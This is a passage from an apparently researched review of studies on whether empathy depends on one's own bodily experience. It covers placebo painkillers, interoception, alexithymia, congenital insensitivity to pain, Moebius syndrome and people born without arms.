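A more direct test is to reduce people's own pain and see whether their empathy changes too. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) did this in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* with a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient that they described as a strong painkiller. Of 102 participants, 49 took the pill and 53 did not. All rated shocks to themselves and to another person, and said how unpleasant it was to witness the other person's shocks.

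The placebo group gave lower ratings for their own pain (by 0.79 standard deviations), the other person's pain (0.52) and unpleasantness (0.44). They also had less activity in the left anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, both when they received a shock and when the other person did. The researchers had told participants that the treatment did not affect the other person's pain, so participants had no obvious reason to think that those shocks hurt less.

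In a second experiment, 50 people received the placebo, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors through which the body's own opioids relieve pain. The naltrexone group gave higher ratings for their own pain, the other person's pain and the unpleasantness of watching it. The placebo's effects on pain and empathy therefore both seem to depend on the opioid system.

These results fit one prediction of simulation theory, that people's errors about others should be biased towards what they would feel themselves. But someone who has just found a shock fairly mild might infer from her own pain that it can't be very painful for anyone else, without re-creating the other person's state. Her belief that she has taken a painkiller might also influence her ratings.

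If people simulate the sensory details of an injury, a painkiller that works on one hand should mainly reduce empathy for other people's pain in the same hand. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, preregistering their predictions and methods before collecting data. They put a placebo gel on participants' right hands and a "control" gel on their left. They analysed only the 45 people in whom the placebo worked, who rated the pain of shocks to the right hand at 3.64 on average, compared with 5.26 for the left.

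The participants then looked at pictures of people hurting one of their hands, along with harmless pictures. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated pain 5.42 points higher in the painful pictures than in the harmless ones for right hands, and 5.38 points higher for left hands. Unpleasantness ratings also showed no clear difference between the treated and untreated sides. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 8 to 1 for pain and 14 to 1 for unpleasantness, which is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone.

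In an exploratory comparison, these participants found the pictures less unpleasant overall than did 38 people who rated them online without a placebo. The placebo might have reduced empathy generally, but the two groups also differed in where and how they took part.

The role of bodily sensation remains unsettled. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* reports that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, an area where Singer and colleagues had found a response only to a person's own pain. In another experiment, disrupting the primary somatosensory cortex changed how closely people's donations followed the pain they perceived in someone else. This suggests that sensory processes can influence how people use information about another's pain, even if those processes do not copy the pain's exact location.

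After the first placebo experiments, team leader Claus Lamm wondered whether opioids affect empathy directly or only by changing a person's own pain (University of Vienna, *Reducing our own pain is also reducing empathy for pain in others*). A newer experiment removed most of the influence of belief. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in the other, and told them that both pills would improve the brain scan. The researchers expected naltrexone to increase pain. Instead, participants on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and found it less unpleasant to watch another person receive shocks, but their ratings of the other person's pain did not change significantly.

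Since the two feelings moved together, they may share a mechanism. But a drug that dulled bad feelings in general would have the same effect, and a scanner synchronisation fault left the team without usable brain data. Naltrexone also didn't affect how long participants could keep a hand in cold water. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier placebo studies all came from their own laboratory and still need independent replication. However, another group found that the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) also reduced empathy for pain.

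Reducing people's pain may also make them less willing to help. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which 90 participants could squeeze a handgrip to spare someone between one and five of six shocks. The 45 who had taken a placebo painkiller put less effort into helping, and chose to help less often when it would prevent only one shock. Unlike in earlier studies, the two groups did not differ in empathy, but across all participants, those who found the other person's pain more unpleasant helped more. They may have been more concerned about that person, or they may have wanted to end their own discomfort, the explanation Batson tried to rule out.

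Research on rodents has so far provided less direct evidence on this question. Li and colleagues cite a study in which rodents' sensitivity to pain changed when their cage mates were in pain. Riečanský and Lamm describe a similar result in humans. People who watched an actor receive painful heat found their own heat pain more intense, especially if they had a positive attitude towards him. These results show that seeing another's pain can change how one's own pain feels, but not that the processes behind one's own pain help one understand the pain one sees, as simulation theory requires. Riečanský and Lamm think that animal experiments could test this better, because researchers can interfere with animals' brain circuits in ways that are rarely possible in humans.

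### Mirror-touch synaesthesia

A small minority of people feel the touch they see on others, a condition called mirror-touch synaesthesia. If sharing sensations is important for empathy, we might expect them to have more empathy than other people. *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia* (Banissy and Ward, 2013) discusses the form present from childhood. Some amputees develop similar sensations later in life.

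One explanation is that the brain's ordinary mirroring of touch is unusually strong in these synaesthetes. Banissy and Ward doubt that this fully explains the condition, because synaesthetes' somatosensory areas responded less than other people's to the sight of someone touching a dummy's face. They suggest that synaesthetes become conscious of the mirroring because they distinguish less sharply between themselves and others. In one experiment, synaesthetes began to see a stranger's face as more like their own just from watching it being stroked, whereas most people do so only if they feel matching strokes on their own face at the same time.

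Banissy and Ward found that ten mirror-touch synaesthetes scored higher than other people on emotional reactivity, one part of an empathy questionnaire, with an average of 17.2 compared with 13.6. *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* (Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues, 2016) later compared 46 mirror-touch synaesthetes with 46 people who had no synaesthesia and 36 who associated letters or numbers with colours. The mirror-touch group did not score higher on the questionnaire as a whole or on emotional reactivity, where their average was 12.6, compared with 14.0 for people without synaesthesia. They were also no better at the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test or at recognising emotions in photographs of faces.

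The study relied on people's own reports that they had mirror-touch synaesthesia, and only about half of that group completed the two face tasks. Those tasks measure cognitive empathy, which feeling someone else's touch might not improve. The questionnaire result is more relevant to affect sharing, and it doesn't support the earlier finding. Some of the synaesthetes also reported feeling touch when they watched someone touch an object (a fan, a lamp or a loudspeaker), which has no sensations to share.

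## Are people who sense their own bodies better also more empathic?

A man's heart speeds up as he watches his daughter wait for her exam results. If feelings are partly an awareness of the body, how much of her anxiety he shares may depend on how well he senses that change. People differ in interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, so researchers can test whether people with better interoception are also more empathic.

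### Two opposing effects

Interoception could affect empathy by making a person's own emotions stronger. Ainley and colleagues note that people who sense their heartbeat accurately report more emotional arousal than others for the same measured change in their bodies. If the father feels his racing heart more keenly, he should share more of his daughter's anxiety.

Interoception might also help the father tell his daughter's anxiety from his own. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a rubber hand and a participant's hidden hand at the same time, and many participants begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. *Interactions between interoception and perspective-taking* (Baiano, Job and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people with higher interoceptive accuracy felt this illusion less strongly. A firm sense of his own body might therefore help the father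 see the exams from his daughter's point of view while sharing less of her anxiety.

One of these effects increases affect sharing and the other reduces it. If they are equally strong, people who sense their bodies well will share others' feelings no more than anyone else does. If people recognise emotions by sharing them, those who sense their bodies well may also be no better at recognising emotions. Empathic concern is even harder to predict, because shared distress can lead someone either to help or to withdraw.

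The evidence on self–other distinction is mixed. A later study did not replicate the rubber hand result. In another, people who sensed their own bodies more accurately were more likely to copy the expression on a face that looked straight at them, which Baiano and colleagues interpret as a sign of a weaker boundary between self and other.

### Counting heartbeats

Most of this research measures interoceptive accuracy with the heartbeat counting task. Participants sit quietly and count the heartbeats they feel, without taking their pulse, while a sensor records the real number. Ainley and colleagues used intervals of 25, 35 and 45 seconds and averaged the scores for all three:

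accuracy = ⅓ Σ (1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats)

Suppose a woman's heart beats 60 times a minute, so the sensor records 25, 35 and 45 beats. She counts 20, 21 and 27. Her scores are 1 − 5/25 = 0.8, 1 − 14/35 = 0.6 and 1 − 18/45 = 0.6, and her accuracy is their average, 0.67. This is typical, since the averages in Ainley and colleagues' four groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.71.

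Ainley and colleagues call this score "interoceptive awareness". Many researchers now use that term only for how well people can judge their own accuracy. They use questionnaires to measure how well people believe they sense their bodies, or how often they notice bodily sensations.

A person can do well on the task without feeling a single heartbeat. If the woman in the example felt nothing and just counted seconds, she would get a perfect score of 1. Desmedt, Van Den Houte and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Heartbeat Counting Task Performance Relate to Theoretically-Relevant Mental Health Outcomes?*, review evidence that many people guess this way. When researchers changed patients' heart rates with a pacemaker, the number of beats the patients reported did not change significantly. When researchers told participants to count only the beats they actually felt, average scores fell by half.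 Most people also undercount, so people inclined to report more beats get higher scores. Scores on the task correlate at only 0.21 with scores on another common test, in which people judge whether sounds or lights coincide with their heartbeats.

Some researchers still defend the task. People with slower hearts and a lower body mass index tend to score higher, perhaps because their heartbeats are stronger and easier to feel, which would be hard to explain if everyone were guessing. However, in one study the correlation with heart rate was no longer significant once researchers accounted for people's knowledge of heart rates and ability to estimate time. Heartbeat counting scores could therefore correlate with empathy for reasons that have little to do with the body, or fail to correlate because the task is a poor measure of how well people sense their bodies.

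### Four experiments that found no link

Ainley and colleagues compared heartbeat scores with a different measure of empathy in each of four experiments. Students completed the Interpersonal Reactivity Index in the first experiment and the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy in the second. Visitors to the Science Museum in London took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test in the third and the Director Task in the fourth.

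In the Director Task, participants move objects around a grid of shelves on a screen, following instructions from a "director" who stands behind the shelves. He cannot see some of the objects. If he asks for the small candle and the smallest one is hidden from him, participants should move the smallest candle that he can see.

| Participants | Measure | Correlation with heartbeat score |
|---|---|---|
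| 86 students | Empathic concern | 0.002 |
| | Perspective-taking | 0.10 |
| | Personal distress | −0.12 |
| 34 students | Cognitive empathy | 0.07 |
| | Emotion contagion (affect sharing) | 0.13 |
| 97 museum visitors | Reading the Mind in the Eyes | −0.10 |
| 60 museum visitors | Director Task, accuracy | −0.08 |

None of these correlations differed reliably from zero. Students with higher heartbeat scores seemed to get less involved with fictional characters, but the correlation (−0.23) was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

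Some of these experiments are more informative than others. The correlation between heartbeat counting and empathic concern was near zero in 86 people, so the true figure probably lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and a strong link is unlikely. The result for affect sharing comes from only 34 people and is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.45. In the Director Task, participants were right 61% of the time both when the director's view conflicted with their own and on similar trials without a conflict, so their accuracy may reveal little about perspective-taking. They responded more slowly when the views conflicted, but response times were also unrelated to heartbeat scores.

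Ainley and colleagues think that stronger emotions and a sharper self–other distinction may have cancelled each other out, both in emotion contagion and in the Eyes test. That is possible, but two opposing effects could produce a positive correlation, a negative one or none. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure emotional arousal and self–other distinction separately in the same people. Ainley and colleagues had expected a positive correlation for perspective-taking, and they suggest that people may do these tasks using theory of mind, without drawing on the body.

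### Studies that did find a link

Baiano and colleagues describe a study by Grynberg and Pollatos in which 93 people looked at 100 pictures of painful and harmless situations. Those with higher heartbeat scores rated the pain as worse and felt more compassion and arousal, but not more distress. Ainley and colleagues think this supports their explanation. Greater arousal may have made the pain seem worse, while a clear self–other distinction kept it from becoming the observer's own distress.

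The study could not show whether the higher ratings were more accurate, because nobody knew how much pain the people in the pictures had felt. Observers often underestimate pain, as the emergency nurses did, so the higher ratings might have been closer to the truth. In another experiment, Dirupo and colleagues showed 50 people videos of faces reacting to painful heat or disgusting smells. Those with higher heartbeat scores thought the experiences were more unpleasant, but they were no better at telling pain from disgust. People who sense their heartbeat better may react more strongly to other people's feelings without being better at identifying them.

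Shah and colleagues found better evidence of a link with cognitive empathy. They showed 72 people a film and asked questions about the characters. People with higher heartbeat scores did better on questions such as "What is Sandra feeling?" but not on questions such as "What is Michael thinking?" The participants also estimated lengths of time, which helped the researchers check that the result was not just due to skill at counting seconds.

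Signals from the body can also make people misjudge others' emotions. Von Mohr and colleagues studied emotional egocentricity bias, the tendency to let one's own emotions influence how one judges someone else's. They showed each of 46 participants another person's emotional state at particular points in the participant's heartbeat. Participants with higher heartbeat scores showed more of this bias when they saw the other person's state just as their own heart contracted, which is when the brain receives the strongest signals from it. Those with lower scores showed the opposite pattern. Simulation theory predicts this kind of error, and the result suggests that good interoception could make people worse at understanding someone who feels differently.

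Baiano and colleagues conclude that interoception is mainly related to the emotional side of perspective-taking. But they use "affective perspective-taking" for both inferring another person's feeling and sharing it, so their conclusion does not distinguish cognitive empathy from affect sharing. Nine of the twelve studies they list used heartbeat counting, and only three of those nine included a time-estimation task as a check.

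There is less evidence about helping. *I sync, therefore I am*, a review of research on synchrony between brain and body, cites a study that used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. People who sensed their heartbeat more accurately gave away more. They may have cared more about the other player, but people also give for other reasons, such as a sense of fairness.

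Some studies concern spatial perspective rather than emotion. Erle had 101 people pick out objects on a table from the viewpoint of someone sitting elsewhere. Those with higher heartbeat scores were faster and more accurate. Baiano and colleagues suggest that this task, unlike the Director Task, requires people to imagine their own body in another position.

Heydrich, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Interoception and Empathy Impact Perspective Taking*, manipulated a bodily signal instead of measuring sensitivity to it. Twenty people imagined themselves in the position of a figure on a screen and said whether its marked hand was the left or the right. An outline around the figure flashed in time with the participant's heartbeat in some blocks and 400 milliseconds late in others. When the figure faced them, the ten people with higher scores on an empathy questionnaire took an average of 488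 milliseconds to respond with matching flashes and 542 with late ones. The other ten showed no reliable difference. The groups were very small, and the task tested whether people could take a figure's spatial perspective, not whether they could tell how someone felt.

### What people believe about their own bodies

Questionnaire studies have larger samples. Campos, Rocha and Barbosa (2023), in *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, surveyed 515 people online. People who believed they sensed their bodies accurately also reported more cognitive empathy, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation with affective empathy was almost zero (−0.001). Neither kind of empathy was reliably related to how often people said they noticed bodily sensations.

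Confidence alone could produce this pattern, because people who are generally confident in their perceptiveness would say that they read both their own bodies and other people well. In the cognitive part of the empathy questionnaire, people rate how good they are at something, with items like "I can easily work out what another person might want to talk about", while in the affective part they report how they react, with items like "I am very unhappy when I see someone cry". If the answers were accurate, they would suggest that sensing one's body helps one understand other people's feelings but not share them.

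The survey also covered psychopathic traits. People who scored high on meanness, which includes callousness and a lack of attachment to others, reported much less affective empathy (−0.42). They did not report reliably different interoception once the researchers accounted for difficulty identifying their own feelings. Callous people therefore don't seem to see themselves as less aware of their bodies than other people are.

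A performance test of cognitive empathy gave a different result. In *On the Embodiment of Social Cognition Skills*, Canino, Raimo and colleagues (2022) asked 82 people to say what the characters in short stories felt. People who reported more frequent bodily sensations, such as a thudding heart or sweaty palms, were slightly worse at identifying negative emotions (−0.22). People can notice many sensations without interpreting them correctly, and noticing many can be a sign of anxiety or illness.

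In a sample of 26 people, *Shared Characteristics of Intrinsic Connectivity Networks Underlying Interoceptive Awareness and Empathy* reports a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between self-reported body awareness and a combined score for empathic concern and personal distress. Personal distress accounted for most of the correlation, and empathic concern alone was not significantly related to body awareness. People score higher on the body awareness questionnaire if they trust their body and can control their attention to it, so high scorers may be calmer when others are upset without being less caring.

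These studies may be testing empathy for the wrong states. If sensing one's own body helps people understand others, it should help most with bodily states such as hunger, breathlessness or nausea. Yet *Development and validation of the Interoceptive States Vocalisations (ISV)* notes that very little research has examined how well people detect such states in others.

### Difficulty identifying one's own feelings

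People with alexithymia have persistent difficulty identifying and describing their own feelings. They may notice that their stomach is tight without knowing whether they are hungry, ill or afraid. If people understand others' feelings through their own, those with alexithymia should also have trouble understanding what others feel.

In Campos and colleagues' survey, people with more alexithymia reported less cognitive empathy (−0.32) but no less affective empathy (0.09). They may be upset by a friend's distress without being able to say what the friend is feeling. Campos and colleagues also cite a systematic review that links alexithymia to difficulty inferring other people's emotions, so the evidence is not limited to self-reports from one survey.

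It is less clear that poor interoception is the cause. Desmedt and colleagues combined 23 results on alexithymia and heartbeat counting and found an average correlation of −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.15). This does not support the idea that people with alexithymia cannot detect their heartbeats, though the task may be a poor measure.

Questionnaires about interoception do show a relationship with alexithymia, but it depends on which questionnaire researchers use, according to a review of 32 studies by Van Bael, Scarfo and colleagues (2024), *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between subjective interoception and alexithymia*. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Campos and colleagues may explain why. It found that people with more alexithymia reported noticing bodily signals more often but perceiving them less accurately. They may feel sensations but have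 trouble working out what they mean.

Alexithymia also complicates research on autism. Klein, Witthöft and Jungmann (2025) report in *Interoception in individuals with autism spectrum disorder* that about half of autistic people have it. They combined five studies and found no significant difference in heartbeat accuracy between autistic and non-autistic adults, though the autistic groups scored slightly lower. An earlier brain-imaging study by Bird and colleagues linked empathic responses in the insula to alexithymia, not autism. Researchers who compare autistic and non-autistic people without measuring alexithymia could easily attribute a difference to autism when it has more to do with trouble identifying feelings.

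### When bodily feeling or bodily responses are disrupted

Nearly everyone in these studies had a normally functioning body, and they differed only in how much they noticed its signals. Comparing them tells us little about what would happen if those signals were severely disrupted or missing, which is the more relevant case for proposals to give AI a form of interoception. A few clinical cases are closer to that situation.

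People with depersonalisation-derealisation disorder feel detached from their bodies or surroundings, though they know that the feeling is not literally true. *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* (Sedeño, Couto and colleagues, 2014) is a study of JM, a 23-year-old man with the disorder. He sometimes felt that his hands were changing size or that his body was floating, and his own voice sounded distant and unfamiliar.

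JM had to tap a key in time with a heartbeat. He did as well as five healthy men when he followed a recording or heard his own heartbeat through headphones, so tapping itself was not the difficulty. He did worse than they did in three of the four rounds in which he had to rely on sensation alone. But the test was lenient. At slow heart rates, a tap counted as correct up to three-quarters of a second after a beat, so steady tapping at roughly the right speed could earn a good score.

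On the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, JM scored lower than another five healthy men on perspective-taking and empathic concern, but not on personal distress. He also watched 24 animated scenes in which one person hurt another deliberately, hurt them by accident, or did something harmless. When the harm was deliberate, he felt less sad for the victim and less upset about what happened.

JM's responses to the harmless scenes make it harder to say that he simply felt less for others. When one person handed another a book, for example, he reported more sadness and discomfort than the healthy men did, and he was worse at judging whether such actions were intentional. He also had two anxiety disorders, although his scores for current anxiety and depression were similar to those of the first control group. Sedeño and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot settle, with one patient and such small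 control groups, whether poor interoception reduces empathy. A general sense of unreality might have affected both JM's interoception and his empathy.

The autonomic nervous system controls heart rate, blood pressure and sweating without conscious effort. When it fails, frightening or upsetting events cause less bodily arousal. In *Autonomic contributions to empathy*, Chauhan, Mathias and Critchley (2008) gave an emotional empathy questionnaire to 15 patients with primary autonomic failure. The patients scored lower than both younger and older healthy people, and differences in age, sex or mood did not explain the result.

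This is some of the most direct evidence that bodily arousal contributes to sharing feelings, but it consists of 15 people's self-reports. Patients who have noticed that their hearts no longer race might call themselves less emotional even if they are just as moved by other people. An earlier paper, *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), bases the conclusion in its title on neuropsychological tests of patients with pure autonomic failure.

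The two findings are compatible if bodily arousal makes shared feelings stronger but people can understand and deal with others without much of it. Neither can show whether someone could learn to empathise without ever having had normal bodily responses, because autonomic failure of this kind usually begins in middle age or later, after decades of normal responses to other people's distress.

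## Can people understand feelings and actions their own bodies never produced?

Some people are born without arms, or without the ability to feel pain or move their faces. Unlike people who develop such conditions later in life, they have no earlier experience to draw on. If understanding others meant reusing one's own matching experience, someone who had never felt pain should have trouble understanding the pain of a stranger's broken ankle.

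### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt pain from an injury, often because of an inherited disorder of the thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, quotes a report on one woman with the condition who often smelled her own burning flesh before she noticed she was injured.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested whether such people recognise pain in others. The Neurocritic's blog post about the study, *Misery and Empathy* (2006), describes the method. None of the 12 patients grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them, pressed hard on their skin or exposed it to temperatures of 0°C and 50°C. The patients then judged other people's pain from three kinds of evidence. They rated descriptions of events, such as having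 a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, from 1 to 10. They also looked at faces that expressed pain and watched clips of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a woman falling on a treadmill, in which they could neither see nor hear the victim's reaction.

The patients rated the described events much as other people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But they gave the accidents in the clips lower ratings, which varied more from patient to patient, and they found the clips less upsetting.

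The descriptions are the weakest test of understanding, because someone can learn from conversation that having a tooth drilled hurts more than a mosquito bite, just as a blind person can learn that grass is green. The faces are a better test, though people can learn what a grimace means by watching others and hearing them complain. For the accidents, observers had to judge from the fall itself how much it hurt, and those who had never felt pain judged differently from the others.

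Simulation theory predicts that difference, because patients who imagined themselves in the same fall would not imagine any pain. But theory-theory can also explain it as a gap in the patients' knowledge, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two theories. Most people have learned from their own falls which kinds hurt most, whereas the patients had to rely on what others told them, and few people describe falling on a treadmill.

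The patients' lower ratings were probably less accurate, since observers tend to underestimate pain, but nobody knew how much pain the people in the clips had felt.

The patients scored about the same as other people on a questionnaire about how strongly they feel what others feel. Patients with higher scores also saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but the researchers found no such link in the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues suggest that people who can't feel pain may greatly underestimate it in others unless they are empathic enough to compensate. But believing that others are in severe pain could also make someone feel more for them.

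### How patients without pain respond to it in the brain

Danziger's team later scanned 13 people with the condition and 13 without it while they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. According to ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), the researchers expected the patients to have less activity in the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, on the theory that these areas resonate automatically with other people's pain. They also expected the patients to rely on areas near the midline of the brain that people use to take someone else's emotional perspective.

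*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that both areas responded in the patients as well as in the comparison group, so the first prediction failed. Singer and colleagues had found that roughly these areas responded both to a woman's own pain and to her partner's. The patients had no pain of their own to re-create, so the activity must have come from something else. Danziger's team think it may reflect how upsetting the sight was. Grief and social exclusion also activate these areas, and the patients may have drawn on such experiences to understand physical pain.

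The evidence for the second prediction is less direct. Among the patients, but not the comparison group, people with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline brain areas. *Walking a fine line* reports that these areas included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and, when the patients looked at faces, part of the posterior cingulate cortex. Danziger's team interpret this as compensation, with the patients using perspective-taking in place of simulated pain.

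That interpretation is plausible, but 13 people per group is very few for comparing correlations. A correlation can be significant in one small group and not in another even if the groups don't really differ. This correlation also involved questionnaire scores, so it doesn't show that midline activity helped the patients judge anyone's pain correctly. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* gives other explanations for the scans. The insula and cingulate cortex may respond to anything important, or the patients' brains may have developed differently because they never felt pain.

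In the comparison group, people whose insula and mid-cingulate cortex were more active had more physical arousal, but this was not true of the patients. Jarrett takes this as a sign that the comparison group simulated the pain in a more bodily way. However, the patients' inherited disorder can also affect the autonomic nerves, so their bodies might have responded unusually to any upsetting sight.

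The two studies suggest that people can recognise pain they have never felt. The evidence on affect sharing is less clear, because the patients described themselves as no less empathic than other people but were less upset by the accidents.

### People who have never smiled or frowned

Moebius syndrome is a rare condition in which the nerves that control the face do not develop properly before birth. People with the syndrome typically cannot smile, frown or grimace. If people recognise an expression by covertly imitating it, people who have never made that expression should be worse at recognising it.

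Vannuscorps and colleagues tested this prediction in 11 people with the syndrome and 25 highly educated young adults without it. The researchers chose five difficult tasks, including some in which supporters of motor simulation expect it to matter most. Participants identified the emotion in faces shown for 150 milliseconds and, in a separate task, for one second. They watched video clips of expressions, some at 40% of full intensity. They also took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test and tried to tell genuine smiles from fake ones.

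A participant had to meet three criteria to count as normal:

- She scored no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison group's average on every task.
- She did no worse on these tasks, relative to the comparison group, than at recognising faces or hearing emotion in a voice.
- She confused the same emotions with each other as the comparison group did.

Two of the 11 people with Moebius syndrome met all three. One of them was among the most severely paralyzed in the group. When these two tried to imitate six basic expressions, people watching the videos could not tell which ones they were attempting.

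A single exception refutes a claim of strict necessity, so two people are enough. The group's average is less informative because Moebius syndrome often affects vision too, and poor vision alone could lower the average.

The argument assumes that these two people could not simulate expressions. The syndrome affects nerves outside the cerebral cortex, so their motor cortex might still contain a plan for smiling that they can never carry out. Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that the motor cortex does not seem to represent limbs that have been missing or paralysed since birth, and that it uses the space to represent neighbouring body parts instead. Even if such a plan existed, a person who had never carried it out could not have learned from experience which feeling goes with it.

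It is harder to say why the other nine fell short, because failing to meet the standard does not show that a person's facial paralysis caused a problem. The standard was strict, since about 20% of people without any impairment would fail any given task. If scores on the five tasks were unrelated, only about a third of unimpaired people would pass all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The true figure is probably higher, because people who do well on one such task tend to do well on others.

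For some of the nine, poor vision is a better explanation. Participants who did worse on the first three tasks also tended to do worse on a test of basic visual perception. Seven of the nine did at least as badly at recognising faces or hearing emotion in voices, neither of which should require them to imitate a facial expression. Only one person did significantly worse on an expression task, the one with genuine and fake smiles, than on all three comparison tasks. In *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence*, Bate and colleagues similarly suggest that poor vision and missing eye movements may explain why five of their six participants had trouble with faces. Paralysis may still have made a smaller contribution.

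### More sensitive tests

*On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception* (Japee, 2024) argues that earlier studies probably missed subtle impairments. Japee's team measured how strong an expression had to be for people to detect it. People with Moebius syndrome needed stronger expressions of happiness and fear than other people, and were also less sensitive to facial movement. But they had no trouble perceiving body movement, recognising emotion from posture or matching pictures of the same face.

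Poor vision in general does not easily explain this pattern, which is some of the best evidence that facial paralysis itself makes expressions harder to recognise. But the cause could be a lack of practice rather than a lack of motor simulation. Japee notes that people get better at recognising expressions when they have seen more of them. If people smile less at a child who does not smile back, that child may see fewer expressions while growing up.

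De Stefani and Sessa (2024), in *Sensitivity to Basic Emotional Expressions and the Emotion Perception Space*, also used a highly sensitive test and found a remaining deficit in 11 adults with the syndrome, compared with 33 without it. Some of the 11 may have scored normally even though the group's average was lower. But the result suggests that a more sensitive test might have found a small deficit in the two people who met Vannuscorps and colleagues' criteria.

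People who do well may also be using a different method. Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions*, with seven people who had Moebius syndrome and seven who didn't. Biologists call a system "degenerate" when different structures in it can do the same job. Participants saw a face that blended two emotions, such as sadness and anger, and judged whether a second picture was identical or slightly different. For comparison, they did the same with blends of a horse and a cow. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

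Accuracy did not differ significantly between faces and animals, either in people with Moebius syndrome or in people without it. However, people without the syndrome responded about 170 milliseconds faster to faces than to animals, while people with it responded about 50 milliseconds slower to faces. In brain recordings of people without the syndrome, faces produced more activity than animals in premotor and other frontal areas about 170 to 210 milliseconds after the picture appeared. In people with it, the corresponding difference came at about 260 to 330 milliseconds and was mainly in the temporal lobe and the underside of the frontal lobe. Sessa and colleagues conclude that most people use motor simulation, while people with Moebius syndrome compensate with a visual route that depends more on the shape of the face.

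Scalp electrodes locate brain activity only approximately, and premotor activity in people without the syndrome might come after recognition rather than cause it. Vannuscorps and colleagues also doubt that their two participants used an unusual method, because the participants made the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else. But different methods could lead to the same mistakes if people confuse emotions mainly because the expressions look alike.

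Facial motor simulation is not necessary for recognising expressions, even if people with Moebius syndrome compensate for its absence, because compensating would mean recognising expressions another way. Compensation does matter when asking whether motor simulation helps people who can move their faces. Some evidence suggests that simulation does help them. In *Inducing a Concurrent Motor Load Reduces Categorization Precision for Facial Expressions*, ordinary observers categorised similar smiles less precisely while doing a motor task. Japee describes a study of people with Bell's palsy, a paralysis of one side of the face that can come on suddenly in adults, who have had much less time to adapt. They were slower than other people to recognise expressions but not to recognise whose face it was.

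All these experiments tested cognitive empathy, and people with Moebius syndrome might recognise an expression without sharing the feeling in the usual way. *Facial Expression Time Processing in Typical Development* cites studies in which the autonomic nervous systems of people with the syndrome responded unusually to emotional faces. That could mean they shared the emotion less, but a bodily response does not directly measure feeling.

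### People born without arms

In 2016, Vannuscorps and Caramazza reported on five people born without arms or with only partly developed ones. Participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing a guitar. They saw longer and longer parts of each clip, from a third of a second to about two and a half seconds. All five recognised the actions as early as other people did.

In a second, much harder task, participants watched an actor shown only as 12 moving dots at the main joints. Three of the five were worse than expected at recognising arm actions, but the other two were not. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision can be enough to recognise actions even in extremely poor viewing conditions.

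The researchers later changed their minds after a reanalysis suggested that about 30% of the general population would show a bigger advantage for arm actions than those two participants had. A small deficit was therefore still possible, so they tested three more people for their 2023 paper. The eight participants together still showed no sign of a problem with the mimed actions. The data were about six times more likely if people born without arms were at least as good as others than if they were worse.

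The results with moving dots were different. The table gives the median number of actions participants recognised, out of 20 of each kind. It leaves out the eighth participant, who was also born without legs.

| Group | Arm actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without arms | 10 | 18 |
| 27 people with arms | 14 | 17 |

The eighth participant was worse than people with limbs at recognising both kinds of action. But when an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised almost all of them. So people born without arms knew the actions and had trouble only when the view was poor.

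This fits Vannuscorps and Caramazza's suggestion that covert imitation helps keep a movement in memory. Another experiment also supports the suggestion, because people born without arms were worse at remembering hand postures for even a few seconds. Moving dots are an unusual sight, but something similar might happen when a real action is partly hidden or unfamiliar.

Not all the participants completely lacked hands. One woman had working hands attached close to her shoulders, and some others had a few fingers. These participants might have learned something about hand movements from their own hands or fingers, which makes their normal performance with the mimed actions less surprising. But that doesn't explain why those with no arms or hands at all also did well.

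Ostarek and Bottini describe another task in which researchers can easily mistake something else for motor simulation. Participants see a picture of a hand at some angle and decide whether it is a left or right hand. They usually take longer if it would be awkward to hold their own hand in that position, and many researchers took this as evidence that they imagine moving their own hand. But some studies have found the same effect in people born without arms, who may have learned which positions are awkward by watching others. Other studies have not found the effect in people with similar conditions.

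Someone without hands can also achieve the goal of a hand action with another part of the body. Brain scans show that when people born without arms watch hand actions, areas that control their feet and mouths become active. A supporter of simulation could say that these people understand someone picking up a cup by simulating how they would do it themselves. Vannuscorps and Caramazza instead think that people first recognise the action visually, and that this recognition then activates whatever movements they would use to perform it.

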